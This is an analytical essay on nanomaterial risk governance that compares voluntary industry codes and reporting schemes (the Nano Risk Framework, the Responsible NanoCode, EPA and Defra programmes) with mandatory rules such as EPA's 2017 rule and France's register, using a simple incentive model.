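DuPont, an American chemical company, and Environmental Defense, a campaign group that later criticised EPA's program, spent two years on the Nano Risk Framework and launched it in June 2007. Environmental Defense described it as a six-step process for identifying, assessing and managing risks. A company applies the framework to one material in one use and records its information, assumptions and decisions on a worksheet that is 14 pages long when blank.

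DuPont tested the method on its own products, including DuPont Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide powder that protects plastics from sunlight. DuPont announced the product at the launch of the framework, according to ConfectioneryNews' *New nano product protects plastic from sunlight* (2007), and later filed its worksheet under the Stewardship Program.

The first step is to describe the material and its intended use. DuPont meant the stabiliser for films, packaging, construction and transport. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' product inventory describes the particles as spherical to polyhedral, with 10–20% of the powder nanosized, and DuPont said that a significant fraction was larger than 100 nanometres. Such a share depends heavily on whether it is measured by number of particles or by weight. In a hypothetical powder containing only 50-nanometre and 150-nanometre particles,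 each large particle weighs 27 times as much as a small one. If the small ones make up 15% of the particles, they account for less than 1% of the weight, but if they make up 15% of the weight, they account for 83% of the particles.

In the second step, the company profiles the material's properties, hazards and exposures over its whole life. For a plastic additive, that life runs from loose powder in the factory, through the customer's mixing equipment and the finished film, to landfill or recycling. The hazard profile starts from a base set of tests, which typically covers effects on the lungs, skin, eyes and aquatic life, toxicity if swallowed, and genetic damage. Environmental Defense called the framework's base set a bare minimum for a thorough risk assessment.

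The third step is to evaluate the nature, size and probability of each risk, rank the gaps in the data and decide how to deal with them. The company can fill a gap with a test or assume a reasonable worst case. If nobody has measured how much dust escapes when a worker empties a bag of powder, for example, the assessor can assume a high but plausible amount and see whether the risk is still acceptable. Missing data count against the product, which gives the company a reason to collect them. The framework also calls for more information as a material moves from the laboratory to commercial production, so a company can begin with many gaps but is not supposed to go to market with them.

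DuPont's toxicologists ran a base set of tests to fill gaps in the hazard data on ultrafine titanium dioxide, the class of material to which the stabiliser belongs. Newly developed particles caused little inflammation or damage in rats' lungs. Many tests in such a set are short, so good results are weak evidence that years of exposure would be safe.

In the fourth step, the company compares ways of controlling the risks and recommends one. In the fifth, it decides whether to continue, records its reasons and shares suitable information with people inside and outside the company. At this step, DuPont decided to sell the stabiliser. In the sixth and last step, the company reviews the assessment on a schedule and whenever important new information appears.

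The framework does not require an outsider to check the result, and its two sponsors said it was no substitute for government regulation. DuPont adopted it. Linda Fisher, a DuPont executive, said the six steps were already part of the company's mandatory product safety process, according to Trellis' *DuPont and Environmental Defense Address Nanotech Risks*. DuPont also sent EPA a 35-page risk assessment for a polyester, Crystar 6920.

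It is less clear who else used the code. Mantovani and colleagues thought it was probably the most detailed and practical one available, but critics said it favoured large companies because small developers lacked the necessary knowledge. Environmental Defense pointed out that it allowed for precautions where testing was incomplete. The method may have lasted longer than the list of adopters suggests. StatNano, a nanotechnology information site, lists a later technical report that describes a very similar process, although the similarity does not prove that the report drew on the code.

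### The Responsible NanoCode

The Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association began work on the main British code, the Responsible NanoCode, in 2006. A body that shares technical knowledge between companies and researchers joined them later. The Royal Society's *'Responsible NanoCode' for business to be developed* (2007) announced a set of principles for everyone from researchers to retailers. Eight companies, including BASF, Tesco and Unilever, helped to write the principles, as did academics, a trade union, the consumer group Which? and the development charity Practical Action.

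The group agreed on seven principles. A company should:

- make its board or a senior executive accountable for its work with nanotechnologies;
- identify the people with a stake in that work and respond to their views;
- ensure high standards of health and safety for its workers;
- assess and minimise risks to the public and the environment throughout a product's life;
- consider wider social and ethical effects;
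- encourage its business partners to adopt the code;
- report regularly on how it applies the code.

Companies were to "comply or explain" by saying publicly how they followed each principle or why they did not. In a 2010 article in Labmate Online, Simon Collinson of Cranfield University and colleagues explained that the code was never meant to be an auditable standard. It set no performance levels and gave no guidance on definitions or measurement. A company could therefore claim to have carried out a thorough risk assessment, and others would have no agreed way to judge that claim.

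The working group wrote examples of good practice as the starting point for independent assessments of companies, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology accountability* (2008). An independent body was to begin these assessments in 2009, and the founders would ask all nanotechnology businesses to sign the code, or at least support it publicly until they felt able to comply, according to 3BL Media's *Nanotechnology businesses agree ethical guidelines*.

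Cranfield University took on the work and interviewed a range of organisations in a pilot study, but could not find the money to continue, according to SocietyInside's *The Responsible Nano Code (2007)*. SocietyInside is the organisation of Hilary Sutcliffe, who initiated and ran the code. Businesses, research funders and foundations were interested over the years, but Sutcliffe never had enough money to take the code forward on a larger scale.

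Collinson and colleagues called the industry's acceptance of the code encouraging, but Mantovani and colleagues found little implementation about two years after its launch in October 2008. Mantovani's account is more credible, because several members of Collinson's group came from the code's founding bodies and the group gave no number of adopters.

SocietyInside reports that the code's principles later came up in discussions about responsibility in several other technologies, including AI, but it names no AI company that adopted them.

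### BASF's code and the European Commission's

The German chemical company BASF also had its own code, which closely followed Responsible Care, the chemical industry's worldwide programme on health, safety and the environment. Companies in the programme are expected to verify their progress every two years. BASF added a stricter promise to market products only if it could guarantee their safety and environmental impact based on all available scientific information.

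That promise is ambiguous when little information is available, and because the code is internal, the company chooses how to interpret it. If a guarantee requires positive evidence of safety, BASF could have sold very few new nanomaterials in 2008. If it only requires that existing studies show no danger, the promise is easiest to keep for materials nobody has studied.

The European Commission's code, recommended in February 2008, covered research but not products on sale. It called for precaution, sustainability, accountability and the involvement of affected groups. Unlike most company codes, it also included proposed limits on some research for ethical or safety reasons, and a request that governments monitor the code's use.

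None of the countries that Mantovani and colleagues studied had formally adopted the European code by September 2010. The Netherlands came closest, with plans to make compliance a condition of public research funding. The code was voluntary, many researchers had not heard of it, and governments preferred their own schemes. In Britain, the Responsible NanoCode may have reduced interest in it.

A German government-backed commission of industry representatives, officials and campaigners published five principles in 2008, but neither German ministries nor companies seem to have used them much.

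In 2008, members of the Swiss retailers' association, including several of the country's largest chains, published a code that committed them to asking suppliers about nanomaterials and telling customers about them. A supplier that refused to answer risked losing access to much of the Swiss market. Mantovani and colleagues thought this commercial pressure made up for the lack of formal enforcement, although critics noted that the code had no sanctions and no procedure for verifying compliance.

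Companies could pay for an outside check. AssuredNano audited its members every year and could remove those that did not meet its requirements. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified companies under CENARIOS, a scheme launched in 2007. A CENARIOS certificate covered a company's system for managing risk, not the safety of any product.

### What the Cardiff study found in British companies

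Defra funded *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries* (Groves, Frater and colleagues, 2009), which studied what companies did about corporate social responsibility. The Cardiff University team took this to mean a company's obligation to manage its effects on society as well as make a profit. They selected 78 companies that advertised an interest in nanotechnology and were based or had substantial operations in Britain. They left DuPont out of the main sample because the Nano Risk Framework made it an extreme outlier.

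An online search between September and November 2008 for annual reports, policy statements and codes of conduct found 68 documents from 43 companies. Of the micro-companies (fewer than ten staff), 86% had published nothing relevant, as had 73% of small and medium firms (up to 250 staff). Only eight of the 68 documents explicitly mentioned the company's nanotechnology work, and none discussed it in detail. Even among multinationals, only 6 of 22 used any outside auditing.

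These figures measure publication, and a company can take precautions without publishing anything. An eight-person firm that sells powder to other manufacturers has little reason to produce a social responsibility report. The researchers therefore also conducted 22 interviews, seven with public officials and 15 with companies.

The team contacted 50 companies to find the 15 it interviewed. Thirteen declined, many citing confidentiality or the staff time required. Another 15 never replied, most of them makers of consumer products containing nanomaterials. The interviews therefore probably overrepresent companies that were comfortable discussing their precautions, and they provide the least information about consumer products.

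Most of the 15 companies took a precautionary approach in the workplace, minimising and monitoring exposure, mainly because of existing regulation. Larger companies tended to extend systems they had already built to comply with the law. Five smaller companies and two multinationals also credited the values of their directors or senior managers, who had learned their habits in larger technology companies or university laboratories.

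Practice was much less consistent outside the workplace. Small companies regarded formal social responsibility work as expensive, and often lacked the specialists to assess a product from manufacture to disposal. One interviewee said a legal duty to deal with products at the end of their life would stop companies like theirs from manufacturing. Some companies had developed their own toxicity tests because the existing ones did not suit nanomaterials, and thought better methods would encourage more testing before sale.

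Groves and colleagues also listed competing standards, and doubts about whether standards worked, among the obstacles. The choice was confusing because each scheme required something different. The Nano Risk Framework required hazard data on each product, the Responsible NanoCode required an accountable board, and AssuredNano required an annual audit. A small company might have afforded one of these, but could not know which one its customers or regulators would eventually recognise.

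The companies nevertheless thought a code would be a big step forward, perhaps with government endorsement, and almost all thought that going much beyond existing legal duties could be very destructive. The Cardiff team recommended that regulators promote an effective industry code and help companies find expertise. But the Responsible NanoCode was already available when the team recruited its interviewees, and few companies were putting it into practice. Support for codes in an interview therefore did not reliably predict whether a company would adopt one.

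### Why a code's success is hard to measure

Codes are meant to change conduct, most of which takes place inside factories and laboratories, so they have no equivalent of EPA's coverage estimate. Cranfield's pilot relied on interviews and the Cardiff team counted statements in published documents, but neither measured how much dust workers breathed.

Even with such measurements, it would be hard to attribute an improvement to a particular code. BASF helped to write the Responsible NanoCode, had its own code, followed the principles of Responsible Care, took part in the Stewardship Program and was subject to workplace law. If dust levels in a BASF plant fell, any of these could be the cause. To isolate the effect of a code, researchers would need to compare similar plants with and without it, or measure exposure before and after a company adopted it.

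Illness is an even less useful measure in the short term. Any mesothelioma from nanotubes would probably take decades to appear, so there could be no cases in a code's first ten years whether or not the code worked.

### Whether a code can guide companies without hazard data

Supporters of codes can reply that companies should not have to wait for such evidence before acting. The Royal Society's workshop report *How can business respond to the technical, social and commercial uncertainties* dealt with the same problem. A company can reduce risk by limiting exposure, even if it knows little about the hazard.

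Bayer, another German chemical company, took this approach. In its code, it acknowledged that research on the hazards was still under way, but told staff to use nanomaterials in pastes, granules or liquids where possible, and to use effective ventilation and filters where they could not work in closed systems. Colorobbia, an Italian ceramics company, went further and developed a way to make nanomaterials in liquid, so that there was never any loose nanopowder. The method also made it easier to increase production. The German commission dealt with the lack of agreed tests differently, by asking companies in its principles to explain why they considered their chosen methods adequate.

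The Cardiff interviews support part of this defence. Most of the companies took workplace precautions without knowing how hazardous their materials were, so a lack of data did not prevent sensible conduct. However, they attributed those precautions mainly to existing law and partly to their managers' experience, so the interviews provide little evidence that nanomaterial codes changed what companies did.

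The defence is also weaker once a product leaves the factory, because a manufacturer can enclose a machine but has much less control over what customers and waste plants do. A company needs some idea of the hazard to decide whether to sell a material that people may breathe in or release into rivers. DuPont could have its own toxicologists test the material, but a firm of eight people would have had to pay someone else to run tests that might not suit it.

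## The view that the schemes gave companies too little reason to take part

A firm of eight people that received Defra's reporting form would have had to spend staff time on it and trust officials with its trade secrets, and could expect very little in return. Several scholars give roughly this explanation for the poor turnout. They do not object to voluntary reporting itself, but they think the nanomaterial schemes were badly designed by governments, which had already run hundreds of voluntary environmental programmes and could have seen what made some of them work.

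### What the successful programmes had in common

Hansen and Tickner made this case in *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures* (2007), while the British scheme was still open. They studied a sample of the more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States to find what the successful ones had in common. Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007) lists their five lessons and reports Hansen's assessment of the British scheme against them. EPA launched its own programme two months after that article, so the American column below applies the same lessons to EPA's final design.

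| Lesson from earlier programmes | UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme | US Stewardship Program |
|---|---|---|
| Clear incentives, such as lower costs, publicity and technical help | No technical help or favourable publicity in the first year | Public acknowledgement and possibly feedback, but no legal relief |
| Signed commitments and periodic reports | Neither | Neither in the Basic Program |
| Measures to ensure the quality of information | None | Any format welcome in the Basic Program; EPA and sponsors would agree on test plans in the In-Depth Program |
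| Transparency in design, reporting and evaluation | Open design, but confidential data | EPA published non-confidential versions, but set no figure for success |
| A regulatory threat | Weak | EPA would consider the response when deciding whether to use its legal powers, but gave no date for a decision |

EPA did somewhat better than Defra on incentives, transparency and the regulatory threat, and it attracted more participants. This fits the view that companies had too little reason to take part, but the American market was so much larger that the comparison is weak evidence. Defra offered help by telephone in 2008, when its scheme had only a few months left.

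Hansen's doctoral thesis, *Regulation and Risk Assessment of Nanomaterials* (2009), compares the number of submissions to the British scheme with two estimates of the industry's size. One report had identified more than 60 British companies whose main business was nanotechnology, and another had found 372 involved in micro- and nanomanufacturing. The nine industry submissions that Hansen knew of equal at most 15% of the first number and about 2% of the second, though many of the 372 companies probably made nothing that Defra had asked about.

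Hansen sorts incentives into carrots, such as subsidies and technical help, and sticks, chiefly the threat of legislation. His example of a good carrot is the confidential engineering advice that companies in Massachusetts can get under a 1989 law on toxic chemicals, which is funded by a fee on those chemicals. He thought such help would matter most to small and medium-sized firms, which often lack safety specialists and might pose the greatest risks. But the same law also requires companies to account for the chemicals they use and to draw up plans to prevent pollution.

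Hansen and Tickner's main recommendation also combines voluntary participation with compulsion. They wanted any voluntary nanomaterials programme to become mandatory within three years. Companies would have time to learn how to generate the data, early participants would get government help, and competitors who had stayed away would eventually face the same duty. Hansen admitted that regulators and companies might not welcome this, because changing the law is slow and costly. Although he and Tickner blame the schemes' design, the most powerful feature of the design they propose is that the programme would stop being voluntary.

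Fiorino's *Voluntary Initiatives, Regulation, and Nanotechnology Oversight* was more hopeful about voluntary action in the long run. The report classifies voluntary initiatives, compares those for nanotechnology with earlier ones and assesses which factors make success most likely. When the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies published it in November 2010, Fiorino said that such initiatives could complement regulation, prepare the ground for it and in some cases work independently of it. A few failed schemes do not refute this modest claim, but it differs from the position of Hansen and Tickner, who would have given every nanomaterials programme an expiry date.

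### The company's choice as a formula

None of these authors reduces the company's choice to a formula, but a simple one helps to show how their lessons fit together. A company has reason to report if

G − K − qL − hR + pF > 0

where:

- G is the benefit of reporting, such as publicity, technical help or useful feedback;
- K is the cost of preparing the data;
- qL is the expected loss from leaked secrets, or the probability of a leak (q) times the loss it would cause (L);
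- hR is the expected burden if a hazard emerges, or the probability that the company's data help to reveal one (h) times the cost of the resulting restrictions, lawsuits or lost sales (R);
- pF is the expected penalty for silence, or the probability of a penalty (p) times its size (F).

The penalty has a plus sign because a company avoids it by reporting.

Take an invented company and count in thousands of pounds. Reporting brings a benefit of 10 and costs 5 to prepare. The company sees a 5% chance of a leak that would cost 100, which gives an expected loss of 5. It also sees a 2% chance that its data will reveal a hazard, at a cost of 400, which gives an expected burden of 8. With no penalty for silence, the sum is

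10 − 5 − 5 − 8 = −8

and the company stays away. It will report only if the expected penalty exceeds 8 or the other terms change. If managers think there is a 10% chance of a penalty, the penalty itself has to exceed £80,000.

A government that cannot threaten companies can still change the other terms in the sum. Free help with the form might cut the cost of preparation from 5 to 2, and better protection of secrets might cut the expected loss from 5 to 1. The sum is then −1, and a little extra publicity could make it positive. Neither change would be enough alone, since the sum would still be −3 even if the form cost nothing to complete. Hansen told Nanowerk that the best incentives in past programmes had also been a combination of regulatory threat, unbiased support, progress reports and favourable publicity.

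Earlier American programmes show that taking part can be a heavy burden on companies. Under Project XL, which EPA launched in 1995, a company could propose a better way to control pollution at one plant in exchange for relief from existing rules. An agreement took 26 months on average and cost over $350,000 to negotiate, and critics argued that EPA had no legal power to grant the relief. The programme produced only about 40 final agreements. In the Common Sense Initiative of 1994, EPA tried to simplify the rules for six industries. Some companies were uneasy about sharing proprietary information, and some feared that environmental groups would use it to sue them.

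Publicity was also a doubtful reward for nanomaterial companies. According to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, an analyst at the investment firm Calvert Group noticed that companies without nanomaterials had begun saying so in their shareholder reports. If customers and investors saw nanomaterials as a liability, being on EPA's public list of participants might do a company more harm than good.

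### How immature science changes the sum

Data cost more to prepare when the science is unsettled, because a company has to work out which tests it needs before it can pay for them. Paddock's *An Integrated Approach to Nanotechnology Governance* cites a survey of nanotechnology firms in New England which found that nearly all of them, large and small, lacked clear information on the risks. They did not know what to test, which standards to apply or where to find the relevant research.

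The number of variants adds to the expense. Hansen quotes an estimate of up to 50,000 possible kinds of single-walled carbon nanotube, based on 20 structures, four manufacturing processes, five purification methods, ten coatings and a range of lengths. Most will never be sold, but a company with one commercial variant still has to decide whether a published test on another variant applies to its own.

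The benefit of reporting also falls. A regulator who cannot interpret a toxicity result has little useful feedback to offer, and a clean result from a test that nobody trusts will not reassure customers. Suppose that in the example above the cost rises from 5 to 9 and the benefit drops from 10 to 4. The sum becomes

4 − 9 − 5 − 8 = −18

and the expected penalty now has to exceed 18 instead of 8. At the same time, a penalty becomes less likely. Defra had already cited the lack of evidence when it refused to make reporting compulsory, so companies had reason to think that it would not do so soon. The uncertainty that made a strong threat necessary also made it hard to believe.

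### Free-riding and adverse selection

Even a company that wants the industry to report may prefer to leave the work to others. Paddock worried that the public might reject nanotechnology regardless of the evidence on particular products, as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops. Good safety data could help prevent this, but the resulting confidence would also benefit companies that reported nothing, allowing them to free-ride, or share in the benefit without contributing to it.

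Suppose an industry has 20 companies, and each company's report creates confidence worth 40, spread evenly so that every company gains 2. As in the original example, a company that files a report loses 18 through preparation, leaks and hazard risk. If all 20 report, each gains 40 and loses 18, for a net gain of 22. But if one company stays silent while the other 19 report, it gains 38 and loses nothing. Every company has the same reason to stay silent, so the industry can end up with no reports, even though every company would be better off if all 20 reported.

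A general threat of regulation does not solve this problem. If a new rule will apply equally to everyone, a company gains no protection by volunteering, and in a large industry its submission will hardly affect whether the government acts. The penalty in the formula has to fall specifically on companies that do not volunteer. EPA would have come closer to this if it had exempted participants from future reporting rules, which it refused to do. Its motive was reasonable, since an exemption might have left it without data it later needed, but the refusal denied participants one of the few advantages they could have had over competitors that did not volunteer.

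Hansen suggests two ways to put pressure on companies to report. Defra could have published a list of known nanomaterial companies that had not reported. EPA had done something similar in its High Production Volume Challenge, a voluntary testing programme for widely used chemicals, by listing the companies last known to produce "orphan" chemicals, which nobody had volunteered to sponsor. The other idea came from Energy Star, an American energy efficiency programme, which told non-participating makers of office equipment each time a competitor joined.

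Adverse selection is a separate problem because it concerns which companies report rather than how many. Under the improved scheme, with preparation costs of 2 and an expected leak loss of 1, the company with an expected hazard burden of 8 still doesn't report, because its sum is −1. A competitor with a well-studied, apparently harmless material might face a burden of only 1, so its sum is +6 and it reports. The regulator then receives reassuring data and may wrongly conclude that the whole industry is safe.

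The problem is worst when a company already holds a test result that shows serious harm. The probability that its data will reveal a hazard is close to 1, so its expected burden is close to the full 400. No amount of publicity or help with forms will make up for that. Rewards like these can therefore bring in many submissions without bringing in the data a regulator most needs.

The evidence on who took part is limited. Kuzma and Kuzhabekova, in *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance*, compared the companies in the Stewardship Program with one another. Older and larger companies with many businesses besides nanotechnology tended to submit more of the requested information, including specifics on health and safety, and to claim confidentiality for fewer items. This fits the formula, because a large company can spread the cost of a safety department over many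 products, and a leak about one of them will not ruin it. The study cannot show how hazardous the absent companies' materials were, so it supports the argument about costs better than the one about adverse selection.

The In-Depth Program's four volunteers were specialist firms rather than chemical giants, which seems at first to contradict this pattern. But they may have volunteered partly because they expected to have to run some of the tests anyway, since EPA could sometimes have ordered tests of the kind they offered. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, but their participation is what we would expect if a credible legal threat mattered more than a company's size.

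### Whether courts and insurers could supply the pressure

In *'Soft Law' mechanisms for nanotechnology*, Marchant (2014) looks for ways to press companies to join soft law programmes, which have no legal force, without relying on a regulator. Marchant thought lawsuits over nanomaterials were highly likely, because there was little regulation and the public was worried. A company that had joined a voluntary risk management programme could cite this in court as evidence that it had behaved reasonably, while one that had declined would find that harder to show. Insurers could add to the pressure by offering better terms to companies that managed risk well.

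In the formula, this penalty falls only on the silent company, so it avoids the weakness of a general regulatory threat. Hansen, however, counts future liability among companies' reasons not to disclose information. The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates managing risks from reporting them, since liability may encourage companies to follow industry codes but discourage them from reporting hazards. A factory that installs better ventilation under a code gains evidence of care without admitting anything. But a company that sends a government its toxicity data creates a dated record of what it knew, which someone who later falls ill may use against it.

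Insurers could give companies more reason to take part, because they can ask for data before any harm occurs and keep the answers private. Hansen mentions a proposal that insurers refuse cover to any nanomaterial manufacturer that had not adopted an oversight framework such as DuPont and Environmental Defense's. But to charge the makers of dangerous materials more, insurers also need to know which materials are dangerous, and in 2008 nobody could tell them. The threat of lawsuits is also weak if a disease takes decades to appear, because a manager deciding this year whether to fill in a form will heavily discount the chance of being sued.

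### The record of 33/50 and Responsible Care

The 33/50 Program, which EPA launched in 1991, is one of the better-known successes among the older chemical programmes. EPA asked about 8,100 businesses that emitted any of 17 priority air pollutants to cut their releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies chose their own targets and methods, and EPA could not enforce either. In return they could expect public recognition and a better reputation with the agency.

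Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 56% between 1988 and 1995, so the country met both goals. The program did not cause all of this decline. EPA measured from a baseline three years before the launch, so its total included work companies had already done, as well as reductions by companies that never joined. Participating facilities also reported about 30% more activity to reduce pollution at its source for these chemicals than for others they had to report. This is better evidence of the program's effect because it compares the same facilities' efforts on different chemicals, although some chemicals may have been easier to replace.

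About 1,300 facilities were taking part in 33/50 by the end, most of them belonging to large corporations. Even if each had belonged to a different business, that would be only 16% of the businesses EPA had approached, slightly below the highest figure for participation in the Stewardship Program. Jim Willis, who ran EPA's chemical control division, called the nanomaterial response "pretty good responsiveness for a volunteer program", which was a fair description by the standard of 33/50.

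The main difference was that EPA already had emissions data for 33/50, because American law required companies to report their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. EPA therefore knew whom to approach and could measure the releases of companies that ignored its letter. In 33/50 it asked companies to act on information it already had, whereas in the Stewardship Program it asked them to provide the information. Non-participation by 84% of companies is a much smaller problem for a voluntary programme when those companies are still reporting.

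Responsible Care, the industry programme that BASF's nanomaterial code followed, had a less encouraging result. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. As a condition of membership, companies had to accept a set of principles and six codes of management practice. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the emissions register to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members had improved faster, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

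EPA had a similar experience with Performance Track, which it ran from 2000 to 2009. The program offered companies with good environmental records fewer routine inspections and less paperwork, which were much stronger incentives than the Stewardship Program's. By the end it had 547 members. But when EPA's inspector general sampled 30 members in 2007, only two had met all their commitments, and a substantial minority had worse records on toxic releases than their industries overall. Better rewards can attract companies that do little to earn them, which is why Hansen and Tickner also asked for signed commitments and checks on quality.

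### Known hazards, accepted tests and a visible threat

Critics of the incentive explanation can point out that 33/50 had advantages the nanomaterial schemes lacked. EPA had already identified the 17 chemicals as hazardous, so a company revealed no new danger by promising to emit less of them. Companies already measured their releases, so participation required little new data. Congress had strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so companies could easily foresee further limits on hazardous air pollutants. In the formula's terms, the hazard burden and the cost of data were low and the expected penalty was high. Success under those conditions does not show that better incentives would have worked for carbon nanotubes in 2008.

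The objection is strong, but Responsible Care complicates it. Its members also handled chemicals with known hazards and had emissions that outsiders could measure, yet they did no better than other companies. Mature science was therefore not enough to make a voluntary programme work, and the lack of sanctions is still a plausible reason for the poor results. The incentive explanation can be right about those programmes even if it overstates what a better design could have achieved for nanomaterials.

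The best evidence for this view from the nanomaterial schemes is that companies often did not report even information that required no toxicology. A company does not need an accepted test to tell a regulator what it makes, how much of it and for what use. EPA asked for this information but, by its own estimate, received none for most of the nanoscale chemicals in commercial use. Weak rewards and the absence of a penalty explain that gap much better than immature science does.

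Hazard data are a harder case, because a company would have had to pay for tests of doubtful value and then face the consequences of the results. A government could have paid for the tests regardless of the results and spread the cost across the industry through a fee like the one in Massachusetts. That would have reduced the cost to small firms and some of the free-riding, but a company that already suspected its product was dangerous would have had just as little reason to take part.

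## The view that only a legal duty brings the information in

In November 2008, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution urged British ministers to make reporting compulsory, and the Environmental Defense Fund made the same case in the United States two months later. France, the United States and the European Union have since introduced legal duties to report, so the argument can be checked against results.

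### The case for compulsion

The Royal Commission recommended that Defra make nanomaterial reporting mandatory. It also proposed a separate duty, described in the UK Government's reply, for companies to tell the authorities at the earliest opportunity if they reasonably suspected that a material presented a risk to people or the environment. A company that did so would gain some immunity from criminal liability if the material later caused problems.

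This proposal addressed the hardest case for a voluntary scheme, a company that already has an alarming test result. The duty would have made it illegal to withhold the result, and with the immunity, disclosure would have been less risky. But a company that never tests its material has little reason to suspect a hazard, so a duty to disclose suspicions may discourage testing unless the law also requires tests.

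The Environmental Defense Fund based its argument on the results of the American Stewardship Program, whose participants had supplied data on toxicity or environmental fate for at most a few percent of the materials they reported. EPA also could not tell whether a company had reported all its nanomaterials or only some, a problem the group said it had predicted. Richard Denison, a senior scientist at the group who had sat on the committee that advised EPA on the program, said that EPA had "squandered precious time", because the committee had told it more than three years earlier to start work on mandatory measures immediately. The committee had wanted mandatory measures to supplement the voluntary program, so the dispute was partly about whether EPA should have tried the two together or one after the other.

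By then EPA had said it would consider using two sections of the Toxic Substances Control Act: section 8(a) to collect information on production, uses and exposure, and section 4 to require tests. In *Out of Hibernation*, a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, Shudtz (2009) doubted that either would produce much hazard data. Under section 8(a), EPA can demand only existing data on health and environmental effects, which is little use if a company has done no research. Shudtz wrote that before requiring tests under section 4, EPA must determine that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which it can hardly do without hazard data. So even a law that compels every company to answer can leave the regulator without toxicity tests.

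### The British reply

The government agreed in June 2009 that early information about possible risks would be very useful, but it rejected a new legal duty to report suspicions. It preferred to look for "light touch" ways to encourage companies and researchers to come forward through existing networks. It also declined to offer immunity. A company that had met its legal obligations might have a defence in court, as a food business can by showing due diligence, but prosecutors and judges would decide each case. A company with a worrying result therefore had the same reasons to keep quiet as before.

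Ministers were less firm about routine reporting. They had left open the option of making it compulsory if industry ignored a revised voluntary scheme, so they were in effect prepared to see a second scheme fail before they acted.

They hoped the new scheme would be a bridge to future rules under REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, which requires manufacturers and importers to gather and register safety information. REACH already covered nanomaterials, but only if a company made or imported at least one tonne of the substance a year, counting its nano and ordinary forms together. The government accepted that this threshold had limitations and that the test guidelines might need to be extended. It expected a European working group to finish its advice in 2012. The EU's specific duties for nanomaterials took effect in 2020, the year Britain left the EU.

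### Eight years from EPA's intention to its rule

EPA was no faster. It declared its intention in January 2009 but didn't propose a rule until April 2015, and it published the final version on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), a law firm's summary, calls it the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials. The firm mentions heavy public comment and scrutiny by the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' rules for the White House.

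EPA then gave companies more time by moving the effective date from May to 14 August 2017, which made the first reports due on 14 August 2018, according to National Law Review's *Deadline Nears US EPA TSCA Nanomaterials Reporting Requirement* (2018). A *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017) sought a delay until six months after EPA had issued the guidance it had promised. EPA instead issued the guidance on the day the rule took effect, according to a law firm's *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule on Same Date* (2017). By the first deadline, more than nine and a half years had passed since EPA's statement of intent, and thirteen since its first public meeting on a voluntary program.

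The rule, EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, requires a single report on each distinct form of a nanomaterial. Companies must give the form's chemical identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, uses, exposures and releases, and any available health and safety information. They must report what they know or can reasonably find out, and they must report new forms before they start making them. For existing forms, the duty covers only companies that made, imported or processed them in the three years before the rule took effect. A company that sold a powder in 2008 and dropped it before August 2014 therefore did not have to report it.

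The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) welcomed EPA's decisions to reject industry's narrow reading of EPA's powers and to withdraw proposed exemptions for zinc oxide and nanoclays. But the rule is close to a compulsory version of the Basic Program. EPA issued it under section 8(a), so the limit Shudtz described still applies, and a company with no toxicity data can comply without running a test.

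Even so, a compulsory Basic Program could show whether companies have much hazard data, which the voluntary one could not. If they send little when the law requires them to hand over what they have, they probably have little. It is hard to establish how many reports EPA received by the 2018 deadline, or what share contained toxicity studies. EPA later estimated that it would receive fewer submissions because the initial round was over, but that does not show how many it had already received.

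It is unclear from the history whether the voluntary program delayed the law or helped bring it about. In justifying the rule, EPA (2017) cited gaps in the program's coverage and said the rule would fill some of them. The program had therefore given EPA its main evidence that a legal duty was necessary.

EPA could have started writing the rule in late 2005, when its advisory committee told it to. The final rule came eleven years later. The voluntary program might explain about four of those years, up to January 2010, when it was due to end. It cannot easily explain the next five years, which passed before EPA proposed a rule. The Environmental Defense Fund, a party to the dispute, blamed opposition at every step from industry and other parts of the federal government. The budget office's scrutiny is consistent with that account. The program probably delayed the rule, but by less than politics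 and procedure did.

### What France's register collected

France provides the best test of mandatory reporting because its government publishes the results every year. A law of July 2010 requires anyone who manufactures, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare its identity, quantity and uses. Reporting became compulsory in January 2013. The government wanted to know which nanomaterials were in the country, trace them through the supply chain, and gather information for risk assessment.

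The environment ministry's latest report on the register, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026), gives these figures:

| Year of declaration | French organisations | Declarations | Tonnes produced and imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 670 | 3,409 | 494,462 |
| 2014 | 1,490 | 10,417 | 397,131 |
| 2015 | 1,521 | 14,583 | 415,774 |
| 2020 | 1,195 | 10,871 | 346,168 |
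| 2025 | 1,092 | 9,799 | 339,905 |

Participation more than doubled in the second year, so even a legal duty took time to reach many of the companies it covered. The number of organisations reporting has since fallen more than a quarter below its 2014 level. Some may have stopped using nanomaterials, and others may still use them but have stopped reporting. The register alone doesn't show how many did each, because it doesn't list who should have reported.

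The duty also affected companies that it did not bind. Foreign suppliers have no obligation to use the register, but some enter data on their products to help French customers complete their declarations. The number of such suppliers from elsewhere in the European Economic Area rose from 45 in 2014 to 93 in 2025. Their customers' legal duty gave them a commercial reason to help, which neither Defra nor EPA had been able to offer.

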